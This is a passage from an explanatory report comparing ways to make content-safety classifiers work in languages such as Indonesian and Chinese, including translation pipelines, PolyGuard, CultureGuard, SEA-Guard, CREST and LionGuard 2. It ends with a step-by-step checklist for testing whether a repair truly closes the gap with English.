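| Train on local or culturally specific data | Collecting or generating texts, and native speakers to check them | Slang, code-mixing, unfamiliar harms and norms |

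### Translating into English first

This repair leaves the classifier as it is. A translation system turns each message into English, and an English classifier reads the result.

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared four pipelines for detecting toxicity in 17 languages. Two worked on the original text, one with a conventional classifier and one with an LLM judge. The other two translated the text into English first, then used a classifier or a judge. The languages did not include Chinese or Indonesian, and Thai was the only one from Southeast Asia.

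The main comparison was between translating text before classifying it and classifying the original with a model trained on a different kind of text. Translating first gave the higher AUROC in 13 of 16 languages.

| AUROC | Original text, classifier trained on other data | Translated into English | Original text, classifier trained on the same data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
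| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | 0.45 | – |

The count of 13 somewhat overstates translation's advantage. In Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, both approaches scored below 0.5, which is worse than random. All four languages come from one dataset, and scores that low over thousands of texts suggest a fault such as reversed labels, so wins in those languages mean little. Bell and colleagues also picked the best combination on the test data itself. Only one of their classifiers could handle Thai directly, while for the translated route they could choose among several translators and several English classifiers. With the same classifier on both sides, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

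Translation beat a classifier trained on same-language text from the same source in only three of seven comparisons. A platform with its own good Indonesian labels should therefore try training on them before paying to translate every message.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translations. Chinese and Indonesian have far more web text than Malayalam or Telugu, so translation would probably help with them, but that is a guess until someone runs the comparison on native texts in both languages.

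A language model used as the translator may refuse to translate harmful messages. The English classifier then receives a harmless-looking refusal instead of a translation and lets the message through. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused most often in Thai, but refusals fell in every language after Bell and colleagues trained it further on translation examples. An operator can also send every refused message to a human moderator.

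The same small Llama model did poorly as a judge. In six of the seven languages with the least text, translating and then using a conventional classifier was more accurate than either judge pipeline. Newer and larger models may well do better.

Translation does not help with harms that the classifier also misses in English. For example, Llama Guard 3 missed many requests about Indonesian taboos in both English and Indonesian.

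### Training on more languages

Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard directly on 17 languages, using machine translations and 430,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots. Non-violent crime and hate are the most common categories of harm in the translations, while sex crimes and sexual content are the most common in the real conversations. A training set made only of translations would have had the translations' mix of harms in every language.

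*CultureGuard*, a paper from NVIDIA, adapted English examples to other cultures before translating them. A language model first sorted about 30,000 examples into general and culture-specific ones, with about a quarter in the second group. A second model rewrote the culture-specific examples for each target region, for example by changing a question about a fake Social Security card to one about a fake Aadhaar card, the Indian equivalent. Four models then voted on whether the safety label still held, Google Translate produced the translations, and automatic filters removed bad ones. The resulting dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including Chinese but not Indonesian. People checked only a small sample of the adaptations.

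The researchers used these examples to fine-tune a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their earlier guard model, NemoGuard, has the same base model but was trained on English examples, so it is a reasonable baseline.

| F1 | English, before → after | Chinese, before → after | PolyGuard, English / Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX prompts | 97.3 → 96.2 | 77.5 → 94.4 | 91.6 / 91.3 |
| PolyGuardPrompts prompts | 82.7 → 83.9 | 58.8 → 79.4 | 87.5 / 84.9 |
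| PolyGuardPrompts responses | 75.8 → 74.3 | 68.5 → 73.0 | 77.7 / 70.8 |
| CultureGuard prompts | 86.3 → 86.5 | 65.6 → 85.8 | 86.3 / 85.7 |
| CultureGuard responses | 87.3 → 86.4 | 80.2 → 85.2 | 80.9 / 80.7 |

Chinese gained 17 to 21 points on prompts and about 5 on responses. English lost at most 1.5 points on any of these sets. That is a good trade for most platforms, although F1 alone doesn't show whether false alarms rose. The Chinese test texts are mostly translations too, so the gain on native Chinese posts could be smaller.

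The contribution of the cultural rewriting is less clear. Adding it to plain translation raised the average F1 over all the multilingual tests from 81.7 to 82.8. On PolyGuardPrompts prompts, Chinese F1 rose from 75.0 to 79.6, but English F1 also rose, from 81.1 to 84.8, even though nobody had adapted the English examples. Most of the Chinese gain on that set therefore probably has little to do with Chinese culture.

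### SEA-Guard

Rewriting English examples can't produce examples of harms that have no English counterpart. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) instead generated training texts around Southeast Asian culture from the start. Each text began as a specification of a country, a type of request, a safety level and one of 53 topics, such as food, elections or ghosts. One language model turned the specification into detailed guidelines. Another used them to write a prompt in English and in the local language, in the voice of a foreigner or of a local person from one of five generations.

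A language model rated each text ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Texts averaging below 0.33 were labelled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and those in between sensitive. The researchers then deleted texts that a program could label confidently from the words alone, since a classifier can learn shortcuts from them. That left 870,000 examples per language.

The human work was small by comparison. Thirty-two native speakers, ten of them Indonesian, each checked 100 examples. About 80% were good, 12% had correct labels but awkward writing, and 8% were poor in both labelling and writing.

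On SEA-SafeguardBench's in-the-wild prompts about Indonesia, the largest SEA-Guard model caught 212 of the 240 harmful prompts in Indonesian and flagged none of the 240 safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 196 and also flagged no safe prompts, so SEA-Guard improved recall here without adding false alarms. Results on the other two parts of the benchmark are more mixed.

| Indonesian prompts | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | ShieldGemma, 9 billion | SEA-Guard, 12 billion |
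|---|---|---|---|
| General: harmful caught, of 349 | 306 | 169 | 323 |
| General: safe flagged, of 251 | 71 | 23 | 77 |
| Content generation: harmful caught, of 35 | 31 | 21 | 33 |
| Content generation: others flagged, of 180 | 90 | 7 | 95 |
| Content generation: AUPRC | 48.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |

*Counts calculated from the published F1 and false positive rates.*

On the content generation prompts, SEA-Guard caught 12 more harmful prompts than ShieldGemma, but it also flagged 88 more prompts that count as safe. The two models have practically equal AUPRC, so much of the difference may come from their thresholds. Annotators labelled more than half of all the prompts counted as safe as sensitive, and an operator may want some of those flagged. An operator who wants none of them flagged would find SEA-Guard very strict at its default setting.

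The gap between Indonesian and English is small. On the general prompts, SEA-Guard caught 323 harmful texts in Indonesian and 334 in English, and it wrongly flagged 77 safe texts in Indonesian and 75 in English. But Tasawong and colleagues don't report how the base models scored on these text benchmarks before training, so their results don't show how much the new data helped or whether performance in English fell. The same team also built SEA-SafeguardBench, whose three safety levels match those of the training data, so an independent test of SEA-Guard would be more convincing.

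There may also be a trade-off between performance on general harms and performance on cultural harms. In preliminary experiments, adding general safety data to the training set made the models worse on cultural content.

### Training on a few languages and relying on transfer

Even generated data becomes expensive for a hundred languages. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) trained on 13 and relied on transfer for the rest.

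Bansal and Mishra first translated one set of harmful prompts into 100 languages. They used XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, to turn each translation into a list of numbers, then averaged the lists within each language to get one position per language. A clustering program sorted these positions into eight groups. They then chose one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them, and fine-tuned XLM-R on all the data together. The larger of the two models has 560 million parameters, so it takes much less compute to run than a typical guard model.

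The 13 training languages include Chinese but not Indonesian. Indonesian does, however, share a group with Filipino, which is a training language, and with Javanese and Esperanto. Malay, which is very close to Indonesian, is in the group with Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The groups evidently reflect something other than how closely languages are related, perhaps including differences between the translation systems.

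Bansal and Mishra report no separate score for Indonesian. In Javanese, the closest language they tested, the larger model's average F1 over six test sets is 86.3, the same as in English. But four of those sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on them. On the two sets that also contain safe prompts, the model scores about 3 points lower in Javanese than in English.

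Transfer between languages seems to work when the training and test data are of similar kinds. A model trained only on Hindi averaged 83.9 in Assamese, and one trained on Assamese averaged 84.7. CREST's training and test texts all started as English examples of similar kinds. That was not true of the hate speech data that Bokaei and colleagues used, and they found no transfer from English to Indonesian. CREST is therefore better evidence about translated prompts than about text Indonesians write themselves.

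The larger model's result on questions about particular cultures supports that caution. All the questions were harmful, so its F1 of 56.8 means it caught about 40% of them.

### Local code-mixed text

Singapore's government technology agency needed a classifier for posts that mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one without fine-tuning a language model. An embedding model from OpenAI turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier with 850,000 parameters uses them to detect harm. Training takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

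The training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums. They were labelled by three language models, chosen because their labels agreed best with those of six people. The local comments helped far more than public English datasets. Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for the public datasets alone and 81.5 for both combined. Machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments lowered F1, so the team left them out.

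On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 has an F1 of 88.1 in Singlish, 87.8 in Chinese, 78.4 in Malay and 66.6 in Tamil. (One table in the paper swaps the Chinese and Malay headings, but other classifiers' scores on RabakBench fit this order.) These scores are high compared with those of other classifiers, but flagging every text would give an F1 of about 86.7, only about one point below the Chinese result.

On SEA-SafeguardBench, LionGuard 2 wrongly flagged 46% of safe general prompts in English and 55% in Indonesian, a language it was not built for. It caught about half the harmful prompts in Thai and 15% in Burmese, where its AUPRC was no better than random scores would give.

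An Indonesian platform would do better to train its own classifier with the same method than to reuse the existing model. About 20,000 of its own comments, with labels checked by native speakers, might be enough for a first version. The platform would need to test the embedding model first, because Tan and colleagues found large differences between embedding models in each language. They also warn that any change OpenAI makes to its embeddings could require retraining and retesting.

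### A repair that only flags more

A classifier that flags more of everything will catch more threats, which looks like success if the test contains few or no safe texts. NVIDIA's researchers tested their repaired model on two such sets, the Chinese versions of MultiJail and XSafety. The published F1 and recall scores on these sets imply that no classifier raised any false alarms, so the Chinese prompts are evidently all labelled harmful. Recall on the Chinese MultiJail prompts rose from 55% to 93%, but a set without safe prompts cannot measure false alarms.

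The CREST experiments may include a real case. Bansal and Mishra trained one model on Chinese and another on Chinese and Hindi, then tested both on six East and Southeast Asian languages.

| F1 | Safe prompts in the set? | Trained on Chinese | Trained on Chinese and Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | No | 86.9 | 92.9 |
| StrongReject | No | 97.3 | 97.6 |
| RedTeam-2k | No | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| JBB-Judge | No | 88.2 | 92.6 |
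| JBB-Behaviors | Yes | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | 83.1 | 82.2 |
| Average | | 85.8 | 87.4 |

With the second language, F1 rose on every set without safe prompts and fell on both sets that have them. The average rose, and Bansal and Mishra conclude that the second language improved performance, but flagging more prompts of every kind would also produce this pattern. They don't report false positive rates, which would show whether this happened.

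The problem may not show up in F1 even when the test set includes safe texts. In the invented example below, an evaluator compares two repairs on 600 harmful and 2,000 safe Indonesian texts.

| | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts caught | 480 (80%) | 540 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
| Safe texts flagged | 40 (2.0%) | 106 (5.3%) | 40 (2.0%) |
| F1 if half the texts were harmful | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
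| False alarms per 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful | 1,980 | about 5,250 | 1,980 |
| Old classifier's recall at the same false positive rate | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Both repairs raise recall by 10 points and also raise F1, but they differ in the last row. For that row, the evaluator lowers the old classifier's threshold until it flags as many safe texts as the repaired one, then compares their recall. With repair A, recall is equal, so lowering the threshold would have achieved as much as retraining. Repair B catches 60 more threats with no additional false alarms, which no threshold on the old classifier could do.

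Repair A isn't necessarily harmful. If the English false positive rate is 5%, the repair brings the Indonesian rate close to that, though the platform has paid for a training run to achieve it.

Checking whether a text gets the same label in every language is no safeguard either, as the collapse after fine-tuning in HerHealthEval showed.

### Checking a repair

1. Fix the margins before training. "No worse than English" could mean that Indonesian recall is at most 5 points lower and the false positive rate at most 2 points higher. Set a limit for losses in English as well. Otherwise a drop in English recall from 90% to 85% would halve a 10-point gap without helping a single Indonesian user.

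2. Work out how many texts those margins require. If true recall is 90% in both languages, showing that Indonesian is within 5 points takes about 565 harmful texts in each, for 80% power. A 3-point margin takes about 1,570. If both false positive rates are 5%, a 2-point margin takes about 1,860 safe texts in each.

3. Collect fresh native texts in all three languages. None of them should have played a part in the diagnosis, the training data, the choice of threshold or the examples given to a text-generating model. Exclude other messages from the same threads too. If the training data came from March to May, collect the test texts from June onwards.

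4. Have annotators label the texts without seeing either classifier's output, and choose any new threshold on separate texts.

5. Run the old and the repaired classifier on the same fresh texts. Comparing the new result with last spring's figure can invent an improvement. Suppose true recall was 85% all along, but the first 60 Indonesian texts happened to give 80%. That unlucky result is why the team chose Indonesian for repair, and a new sample will probably look better even if the repair did nothing.

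6. Report recall and the false positive rate, before and after, for English, Indonesian and Chinese. A repair for one language can damage another, as happened to Malay when Bokaei and colleagues merged their training sets.

7. Count the changes in both directions. A net gain of 60 threats may consist of 75 newly caught and 15 newly missed, and a paired test uses both numbers. Have native speakers read the 15. If most of them contain the same slang word, the next version can fix that. Do the same with safe texts that only the repaired classifier flags.

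8. Compare the whole confidence interval with the margin. Suppose the repaired classifier catches 90% of 600 English threats and 88% of 600 Indonesian ones. The gap is 2 points, with an interval of about −1.5 to 5.5, so the test hasn't shown that Indonesian is within 5 points of English. With 1,000 texts in each language, the same percentages give −0.7 to 4.7, and the repair passes. The absence of a significant difference is not enough, because with 60 texts in each language even a 10-point gap usually wouldn't be significant.

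9. If the repair fails and the team tries again, collect another test set. After several rounds on the same texts, the team will have chosen whichever version happens to suit them. Also repeat the test when the base model, the translation system or the embedding model changes, because any of these can reopen the gap even if nobody has touched the classifier.
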